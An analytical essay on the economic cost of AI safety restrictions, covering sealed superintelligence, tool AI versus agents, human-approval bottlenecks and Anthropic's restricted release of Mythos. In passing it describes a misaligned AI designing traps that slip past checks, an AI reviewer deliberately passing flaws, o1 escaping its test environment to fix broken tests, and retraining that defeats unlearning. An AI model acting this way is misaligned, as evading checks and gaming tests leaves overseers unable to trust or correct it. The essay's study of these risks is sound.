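No proof can show that a new drug does only what its designer claims. Companies have to test it on people, and those tests can miss rare side effects. If none of 3,000 volunteers has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would affect about 10,000 of 10 million patients.

Regulators accept the risk of hidden defects in drugs from human companies, whose chemists are rarely trying to harm patients. But a misaligned superintelligence might choose a defect because the trials would miss it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking its inventions to studying a machine built by advanced aliens with a strong incentive to trick us.

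Still, full verification is a higher standard than people normally demand. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without a good account of how they worked. What matters is how much harm could get past the checks. Suppose that a sound answer is worth 1 and that checking any answer costs 0.1. Half of the AI's answers are traps, each of which does harm h if people use it, and the check misses a share m of the traps but never rejects a sound answer. The average value of an answer is then

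0.5 − 0.5mh − 0.1

This is positive only if mh is below 0.8. If a trap does 10 times as much harm as a sound answer does good, the AI is worth consulting as long as the check misses fewer than 8% of traps. If a trap does 10,000 times as much harm, the check must miss fewer than 1 in 12,500.

A more capable AI gives more valuable answers, but its traps are harder to detect and could do more damage. For drugs and machines, a sealed AI could therefore become less valuable as it becomes more capable, which is what step 5 of the objection predicts. This is much less likely for theorems, because Lean checks a proof by the same rules however intelligent its author is.

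People could also refuse to build anything they didn't understand. Alice would then carry out a step only after the AI had explained it and she or experts she trusted could see why it worked. Many good ideas are hard to think of but easy to follow once someone explains them, so she might still learn a great deal. But she would have to give up inventions that no human can understand, which are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The disagreement is largely about how much of superintelligence's value comes from those inventions. If most of it does, a sealed superintelligence may be worth little more than a much weaker AI.

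### "Why build it?"

Defenders of containment argue that an AI could be worth building even if it needed such heavy restrictions. They say that a misaligned AI limited to producing text and images would still be useful in research, for instance on new materials and medicines, and could earn its developer hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps more.

No market estimate supports that figure. It rests on imagining that developing a drug becomes as easy as typing a request into ChatGPT and starting the trials. It leaves out the failure rate of the drugs and the cost of the trials, and it is unclear whether the figure is a total or an annual income.

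A sealed AI that earned $300 billion in total would bring in less than half of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone, but one that earned $300 billion every year could be an excellent investment. Even then, its revenue would be less than 0.05% of the $675 trillion a year in Russell's scenario of worldwide prosperity. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company captures only part of the benefit its products create, but the gap is enormous. A sealed AI could therefore be well worth building and still deliver almost none of what advocates of AGI promise.

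Much of the lost value is labour the AI couldn't do, because most paid work involves dealing with customers, colleagues, software or physical objects. A sealed AI could draft a contract, but it couldn't negotiate one or run a warehouse.

Sealing off an AI might reduce its value less for research than for some other work. A sealed AI can't run experiments, but experiments and regulatory approval also slow down an AI that is free to act. Suppose a connected AI finds a promising drug in a month, a sealed one takes a year because people check its work at every stage, and trials take eight years in both cases. Sealing the AI would make the whole process only about 11% longer. This argument works only if the trials are good enough to catch a harmful drug designed to pass them.

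Defenders of containment also expect a misaligned AI to cooperate, because developers would redesign it if it kept giving useless or dangerous answers. But developers can respond only to bad answers they recognise, so the threat of redesign is weakest for the drugs and machines that are hardest to check.

Defenders of sealing have a better argument when they treat it as temporary. A sealed AI might help researchers solve alignment, and its developer could then release an aligned successor. Low earnings would matter less because most of the income would be delayed rather than lost. However, alignment research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, so researchers would have to judge whether the AI's advice was sound. Defenders also accept that a sealed AI would be harder to sell and that companies would probably choose it only if regulation made them.

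### Whether intelligence needs autonomy

Sealing, as described so far, limits what people can do with a superintelligence without making it less intelligent. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter from Stellenbosch University for the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, suggests that constraints could also damage its intelligence. The draft had not yet been peer-reviewed, so the final chapter may differ.

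The argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to build a system with every possible kind of intelligence. Such a system might also need so much computing power and time that its answers to a problem like climate change would come too late. A useful superintelligence would therefore have to be more limited, concentrating on human problems and ignoring irrelevant information, as people do. But its designers wouldn't know in advance which abilities the solution required, so they might accidentally remove one of them when limiting the system.

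The draft then draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that "greater intelligence requires greater autonomy". To solve problems that people haven't been able to solve, an AI would need to set its own goals, gather relevant information and use it to plan. An AI with that freedom could also adopt goals that are bad for people. If this is right, developers can't remove the freedom without losing the problem-solving ability.

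These constraints come mainly from limits on engineering and time, so the argument doesn't directly show what a safety restriction would do. The point about information applies best to a sealed AI, which can't find missing facts or test ideas in a laboratory. Some problems may be impossible to solve without doing so.

The point about goals is less convincing, because an AI can be free to choose how it thinks without being free to act. A program searching for a proof might set itself hundreds of intermediate goals and never do anything except output the proof. OpenAI's model may have gone further and posed its own questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested this to Scientific American, because some of the questions the model answered were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when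 the magazine asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, Lean can still check the model's answers.

Dennett's claim is also about human-like intelligence. The draft itself mentions AI systems that sometimes outperform people at chess or at predicting protein structures, and neither task requires an AI to choose its own goals. So at least some superhuman problem-solving is possible with little autonomy, although these systems are narrow and the draft is about much broader problems.

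The draft points out that some of those problems, such as poverty and climate change, persist partly because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A sealed superintelligence might design a better climate treaty, but governments would still have to agree to it. An AI free to negotiate with them might achieve more, but it would also have far more opportunity to manipulate them.

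## Tool AI: giving up autonomy or generality

Supporters of "tool AI" propose giving up much less than we would by sealing a superintelligence off from the world. They would allow AI in laboratories, offices and factories, but not a system that is autonomous, general and superhuman all at once. They think this would preserve most of the economic value of AGI. Critics reply that customers pay for finished work, and that an AI that has to wait for a person will lose business to one that can work alone.

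### Stopping short of the combination

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car acts autonomously but can only drive. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties and, with much more care, systems with two. He would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, at least until developers can show that such a system is safe and controllable.

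That threshold is very high, as Aguirre acknowledges, so the ban covers less than it first appears to. A general system with limited autonomy that works at the level of an ordinary professional would still be legal under a strict licence, and it could do a good deal of paid work.

Aguirre would enforce the limit by capping computing power and making developers liable for harm. Governments would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 arithmetic operations, more than any system had used when he wrote in March 2025, and would cap how fast a model could run. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers weren't at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they had made it safe enough in other ways. Liability would shift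 some of the cost of expected damage from the public to the developer, making a dangerous agent less profitable compared with a safe tool.

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefits, because people have barely begun to use the models that already exist. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought models of GPT-4's generation were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre also argues that medicine doesn't need a million digital geniuses, because it already has biologists and chemists who could do far more with better tools.

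Neither argument includes an estimate. McKinsey found that only a minority of firms reported any effect on profit. This fits Webb's view that firms have a lot left to exploit, but it fits equally well with the view that existing models aren't good enough.

Aguirre admits one drawback, that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive. He answers that people can still build AGI later, once someone has found a way to guarantee its safety, and that almost everyone will still be able to benefit. At a 5% discount rate, a ten-year wait would cut the present value of a lasting benefit by about 39%. That is a heavy loss, and some people who are ill now would die before the cure arrived, but most of the value would remain.

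Aguirre's biggest concession is that AI would not replace workers wholesale, which he counts as an advantage. Citing modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators, he says that wages rise as AI takes over more parts of a job but collapse once it takes over too many. Tool AI would stop before that point. But Aguirre also says that investors are pursuing a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they would win by automating labour. His proposal could therefore preserve much of the social case for AI while removing a large part of investors' case for funding it.

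### Services, scientists and supervised agents

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems would take the place of a single general agent. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. Together they could cover as much work as an AGI, so in theory the design gives up almost no economic value. Aguirre approves of designs like this because people could follow what the parts were doing, and because only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. He concedes that they might take more engineering than one enormous neural network.

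A harder problem is that customers would want the services connected. A company that links planning, purchasing and coding services, and removes the employees who worked between them, has built something that behaves much like an agent.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025, and it is still largely a research programme. It would keep generality but give up goals and actions. It would form theories to explain data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Bengio expects it to speed up science. He also wants it to guard other AIs by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would break a safety rule, and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Much of its economic value might come from guarding, because a reliable automatic guard would let companies use agents without a person approving every step.

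Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose the smallest sacrifice in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank AI systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, but it can use only functions that people have written. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". They would stop before the fifth level, and they expect semi-autonomous agents to offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

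As a reason to keep people involved, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The burden of such a check is tiny compared with the harm it prevents.

But Mitchell and colleagues also say they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although their own review lists assistance, efficiency and relevance among the things that may improve as autonomy rises. The review doesn't estimate the monetary value of any level of autonomy. The rule's economic effect also depends heavily on what counts as a predefined constraint. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code routinely write and run new code. If confining them to a closed test environment satisfies the rule, it would sacrifice little commercial value. Otherwise, it would forbid one of the most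 popular commercial uses of AI.

### What AlphaFold can replace

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is the strongest example of what narrow AI can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Aguirre, it used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which is far below his proposed caps.

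AlphaFold is much less convincing as a model for the rest of the economy. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over decades, and its developers could test its predictions against known answers. Few jobs have a comparable set of known answers to learn from and test against. Biologists also still have to choose which proteins to study, run the experiments and find out whether a drug is safe. AlphaFold made one task in drug discovery much faster but left most of the others as slow as before.

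Developers could build narrow systems for some of those other tasks. But managing a clinic, for example, involves hundreds of small tasks, many of them too rare to justify a system of their own. A general system is economically attractive largely because nobody has to build a new tool each time the work changes.

Some tasks that look narrow also require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that fairly small AI systems can drive a car reasonably well, but that driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. He suggests a compromise in which developers use perhaps half of their computing power for general training and the other half to make the model excellent in a narrower field. Such a system would be superhuman in its speciality and have near-human general ability. It would probably be worth much more than a purely narrow tool, but it would also need closer supervision.

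### Why agents may beat tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. One is that taking actions has economic value. Drivers want to reach their destination, so a car that takes them there is better than a map that tells them where to turn.

A human supervisor also slows an AI down. Branwen applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double the program's speed. As the software improves, the person causes a larger share of the remaining delay, and the reward for removing them grows.

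Eventually the person may make the results worse as well. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first the human players chose most of the moves, but Branwen writes that by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess favours his argument, because a chess program doesn't work against the player it is helping and a bad move hurts nobody else.

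His other reason is that an AI gives better answers if it can make choices while it learns and thinks. It might choose which examples to study, how long to spend on a question, or when to consult a database. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Branwen adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decide to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance and leaves out any harm the agent might do.

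Results from later models support part of this argument. Aguirre himself reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, did much better than earlier models on hard science and mathematics questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sealed superintelligence would be useless. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its engineers would prefer a docile tool. Their example is o1, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. They add that AI companies are trying to build agents anyway, because customers want them.

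### How tool advocates can reply

Tool advocates can accept much of this and still reach a different conclusion, because many designs fall between an AI that only gives advice and one that can act without restriction. Some trading programs already buy and sell without human approval of each trade, but firms tightly limit which trades the programs can make. When a person would be too slow to approve each action, a company can approve a range of actions in advance.

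The argument about better answers also supports autonomy less than it seems to. A tool can be allowed to direct its own reasoning without being allowed to act, like the program searching for a proof, and it could use most of the techniques Branwen lists. The agent's advantage is harder to dismiss where better answers depend on interacting with the world.

Branwen's claim is mainly about which system wins in a market, but a product that would lose can still be valuable. Suppose an agent would earn 100 and the best tool 60. If customers can choose freely, they buy the agent and the tool earns nothing. If the law forbids the agent, the tool earns 60 and is worth building if it costs less than that. Liability could also favor the tool without a ban. If the agent caused 50 in expected harm and its developer had to pay for it, the agent would net only 50 and lose to the tool.

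Aguirre relies on law for this reason. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the web edition of his essay, he predicts that competition will force companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

All these replies assume that developers can limit one of a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence while increasing the other two. Aguirre admits that this is difficult, because pushing hard on any one of them tends to increase the others. It may also be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent, since often a programmer only has to connect the model to other software and let it run repeatedly.

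Methods for limiting what a model can do are not always reliable, and systems that use them cannot always compete with unrestricted ones. Developers can reduce autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, or "sandbox", but then it can't reach the systems where its work would be useful. They can reduce generality through "unlearning", which trains a model to suppress knowledge of a dangerous subject. This makes the model safer but also prevents some legitimate uses of that knowledge. If outsiders can download the model, several hundred steps of retraining can be enough to defeat even the most resistant methods.

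Limiting intelligence often gives up less economic value than the other restrictions, because many everyday requests, such as summarising a document, don't need a frontier model. The loss is largest in research, where the extra intelligence is the reason for using AI at all.

### The price of human approval

The slowdown from requiring human approval is easier to calculate. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 10 minutes and a person needs 5 minutes to review it. If every task needs a review, a reviewer who does nothing else can approve 12 tasks an hour, which is the output of two agents. A better agent that needs only one minute per task can complete 60 an hour, but the reviewer can still approve only 12 unless reviews also get shorter.

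The company could hire more reviewers, but approval would still be a bottleneck because output would grow only as fast as the number of reviewers. More reviewers also wouldn't make any single task finish sooner. With the original agent, each task takes 15 minutes, including 5 minutes of review. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave those 5 minutes, so by Amdahl's law the process can become at most three times as fast.

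The benefit of reviewing 12 tasks an hour depends on how long each task would take a person without AI. If each would take an hour, the reviewer does the work of 12 people. If each would take only six minutes, the reviewer does the work of 1.2 people, and the agent is barely worth having. In general, the gain per hour of human work is at most the time a person would need to do the task divided by the time needed to review it.

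A more capable agent can therefore be worth more even under a strict approval rule, if it takes on longer tasks and review time grows more slowly than task length. If an agent does a 40-hour project that someone can check in two hours, the gain is twentyfold. If a proper check takes eight hours, the gain is only fivefold, less than half the gain from the one-hour tasks. As with the answers from a sealed AI, the remaining value depends on how hard the work is to check.

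For long tasks, people may still have to do more than check the result. In September 2026 OpenAI said that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention could be a brief correction or hours of help, so the figure doesn't show how much work people did. But limiting agents' autonomy sacrifices less value while they need human help anyway than it will if they stop needing it.

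Software companies offer a good test of what happens when AI speeds up work that people still have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other trends.

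By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Counting only merged pull requests barely changed the estimated effect, and the rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat. The company placed no limit on its engineers' AI use, so other firms may gain less. Developers also chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

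Review capacity did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more requests than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. A safety rule requiring careful human approval of every change would probably have prevented part of the increase in output, or forced the company to move engineers from writing code to reading it.

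The flat reversal rate suggests that reviewing less carefully did the company little harm. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. But developers reverse only the changes they know are bad, so the rate might not rise if a misaligned AI had hidden a flaw in the code.

The evidence from AI developers' public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, but that gap disappeared once the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50%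 in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

Reviewers also use AI. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and between 13% and 23%, depending on the task, let it write review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that teams adopted AI review partly because the number of pull requests was growing.

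Automated review could remove most of the cost of an approval rule. If an AI reviewer cleared 95% of tasks in the earlier example and sent the other 5% to a person, each human reviewer could support 240 tasks an hour instead of 12. Safety would then depend mostly on the AI reviewer, a role Bengio intends for Scientist AI. Using a copy of the agent as the reviewer would save a company even more money, but the copy might miss the same mistakes as the agent or, if the agent were misaligned, deliberately let them through.

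## Claude Mythos: a model offered only to selected organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to sell it to the public. The case is a good test of what limiting access costs, because Anthropic published its reasons, the model's price and some of the results. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the numbers come from Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

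Within a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws, often without human help.

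Anthropic hadn't trained the model to do this. In a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Anthropic limits release of new AI model over cyber concerns*, the company said the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This strongly supports premise 2 of the objection, that the same capability brings both the benefit and the danger.

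The danger in this case was mainly misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained by essentially every measure, but also reports rare, worrying actions by early versions. Good alignment didn't remove the risk from criminal customers. According to a footnote, Anthropic chose to restrict access even though its own safety policy didn't require it.

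### Who could use it

Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Partners could use it only for cybersecurity, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

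Access then widened in stages:

| From (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Also business customers of a code-scanning product, who get its results but can't prompt the model |
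| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organisations |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security teams that qualify for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

The June additions included power, water and healthcare organisations, as Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also gained access. A week later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). US export controls briefly interrupted access to it.

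The August change was the most inventive. Anthropic reasoned that the greatest danger comes from users who can steer a model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. A customer can't ask it to write an attack, and a person must approve every repair. The design resembles a sealed AI with one narrow channel, but the channel guards against the customer rather than the AI. Customers keep much of the value of a security scan but can't use the model for anything else.

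By September, Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* described the restricted model as identical to the public one except for looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic then priced Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Premise 3, that restriction must grow with capability, fits the first step in this history but not the later ones. Anthropic sold its weaker models to everyone and withheld the stronger one, but then admitted more users as the model improved. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the November model scored 89.6% on the company's own test on published flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Better vetting, better monitoring and months of repairs to the software at risk can all reduce the restriction that a given capability needs.

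### What the public and the excluded lost

The largest loss was in uses unrelated to security. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview far better than its earlier models at software engineering, office work and research assistance. Outsiders could not use it for any of these, because even the partners had agreed to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff had been using it since 24 February.

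The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with some subjects blocked. New versions of Mythos followed in June, September and November, so each was the latest for only about 9 to 12 weeks. The restriction therefore lasted as long as Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model. A nine-week delay would matter less if frontier models provided a lasting stream of income, since at a discount rate of 5% it would remove less than 1% of the stream's value. Customers could later buy something better, but a firm that needed the extra capability in April had to do without it.

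Security teams had to wait longer. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time, which would be one in a thousand if 200,000 needed it.

That fraction greatly understates the value retained, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Firefox users without access to Mythos still benefit when Mozilla, the browser's developer, repairs a flaw. But a small company with its own unusual software gets no such help, and a security start-up can't build a product on a model it isn't allowed to use.

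### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mythos also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

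Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that maintainers had learned of 530 serious flaws and patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, about 6%.

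Anthropic expected more patches to follow, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Repair had become the bottleneck, so having more people search the same projects with the model would have added little. This argument doesn't apply to companies that can repair their own code. In three weeks, such companies used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Many of the companies without Mythos could probably have made good use of it.

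The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He gave no evidence for the denial, and outside testing counts against it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. It also ranked first on two academic benchmarks, although Anthropic had supported the development of both.

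His complaint about the data is harder to dismiss. Publishing a flaw before its repair would help attackers, but Anthropic could have released more about severity, duplicates and false alarms without revealing unrepaired flaws. Later evidence is encouraging. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who said in November that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

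### Growth while the best model was off the market

Anthropic's sales grew very quickly during the restriction. On 6 April, the day before it announced Mythos Preview, the company put its revenue run rate at over $30 billion (Fortune, 2026). In May it gave a figure of over $47 billion, according to Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record*, which warns that companies define run rate differently.

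Later figures suggest that this growth was real. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. This implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, an annual rate of $46 billion, which is close to the May figure.

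The growth came mostly from other models, since Mythos Preview had few customers and they had free credits to spend first. It therefore doesn't show whether the limit cost Anthropic much. If a full release would have raised the May run rate to $60 billion, for example, the limit was costing Anthropic more than a fifth of its potential sales. But a full release could also have led to a wave of cyberattacks that drove customers away, in which case the limit made Anthropic money.

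The months after the public release of Fable 5 don't settle the matter either. By the same calculation, quarterly revenue growth slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but this doesn't show that releasing the model hurt sales. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to strong competition, several unpopular Claude models and Fable's rules on storing customers' data, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

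The free credits are the easiest cost to measure. They were worth $100 million at list price, a little over one day's revenue at the April run rate, and the computing power behind them presumably cost less.

### Two causes of scarcity

In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the AI-policy writer Anton Leicht expects selective access to become normal as security concerns, scarce computing power and US government involvement reinforce one another. A new model might go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else might get it months later, and perhaps only inside products that limit what they can do with it. Anthropic's August product fits that last prediction well.

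Leicht's security argument is partly about stopping criminals from using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and partly about preventing distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks developers will struggle to recover their research costs if competitors can copy each model within about six months. Restricting access to prevent distillation protects revenue and may do little for public safety.

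Leicht's argument about computing power would hold even if every AI were harmless, because every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving someone else. He points out that Anthropic was so short of chips that it was seeking capacity from its rival xAI. Such a shortage limits the economic value of AGI, but it isn't evidence that safety restrictions do. More data centres would ease the shortage without making it any safer to sell Mythos Preview to criminals.

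A shortage of chips and concern about misuse may both have limited access to Mythos Preview, but concern about misuse better explains the kind of limits Anthropic set. A company that is only short of chips can raise its price and sell to whoever pays. Anthropic turned away willing customers and restricted what the customers it accepted could do. Leicht also expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last, but the price of Mythos has so far fallen. That evidence is limited, because a model with cheaper tokens can use more of them on each task.

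A chip shortage can also reduce what a safety restriction costs the developer. Suppose a group of chips could earn 100 a day running Mythos or 80 running an older model. Withholding Mythos costs 100 a day if the chips would otherwise be idle, but only 20 if customers are queuing for the older model. Anthropic was probably closer to the second case in the spring of 2026, so the limit may have cost it unusually little, though this did not reduce the loss to customers who wanted Mythos.

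### When exclusivity pays

An access limit might even raise the developer's profit. It makes distillation harder, and it can also make access more valuable to the few who have it. Suppose that 1,000 security firms all have a model that adds 2,000 to the total value of their products to customers, and that the developer earns 1,000 by charging each firm 1. Now suppose it admits only 50 firms, which use the model to win half the market from the rest. The total benefit to customers falls to 1,000, but each of the 50 firms might pay 25 for this advantage, which would raise the developer's income to 1,250.

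Step 5 of the objection would then be wrong about the private case for a stronger model, though it could still be right about the social case. The company would also have a reason to keep the limit longer than safety required.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, and that selective access let the AI companies make money from dangerous capabilities as they considered selling shares to the public. The publicity may also have helped sell other Claude models.

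But Anthropic's conduct doesn't look much like an attempt to sell exclusivity. It gave away credits, quadrupled the number of partners within two months and later cut the price. Its first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with each other, and Google, which builds rival AI models. If Anthropic restricted access for profit, it more plausibly did so to prevent imitation and gain publicity than to charge a few customers high fees.

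### Who chooses the customers

Gatekeeping is open to criticism even if Anthropic wasn't greedy, because a private company was deciding which security firms could use the best tools, and a firm left off the list could do little about it. Leicht accepts that the security concerns are genuine, but he agrees that shutting out start-ups is bad for innovation and growth, because people discover the best uses of a technology by trying it. He also fears a widening gap between countries with access and those without. Quartz (2026) reported that, despite the limit, a small group used Mythos Preview without permission on the day it was announced, through an outside supplier's systems.

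The case for staged access is that defenders needed a head start, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic's figures suggest that a few months could be enough. It projected nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws in the open-source projects it had scanned, or fewer than four per project, and each flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A typical project could therefore fix its flaws in under eight weeks, even if it patched them one at a time. Some projects will have far more flaws than others, and users aren't protected until they install the patches. But these figures still support a temporary limit much better than a permanent one.

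An independent gatekeeper might address some of the complaints. Anthropic suggested that an outside body representing companies and governments could eventually take over this kind of work. OpenAI had vetted users itself for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, but when it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, only customers approved by the US government could use it. Government approval means that a company no longer makes a choice it profits from, but Leicht warns that officials have their own interests. An intelligence agency might delay a model's release to exploit flaws before anyone repairs them, and an administration might withhold access from an ally to win a trade dispute.

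## Claude Fable 5: a public model with blocked subjects

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public at the same price. Both are the same trained system, but Fable 5 has a content filter that stops it from using its full ability in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Comparing the two therefore shows how much a filter reduces a model's usefulness more directly than comparing two different models would.

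### Handing requests to a weaker model

When the filter blocks a request, the user usually still gets an answer, but from Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next-best model at the time. Anthropic's apps tell the user about the switch. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get only a refusal and a reason for it, unless they turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, the filter works in two stages, according to Anthropic's system card. A probe, which is a detector attached to the model's internal workings, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The filter blocks the exchange or lets it through based on both results.

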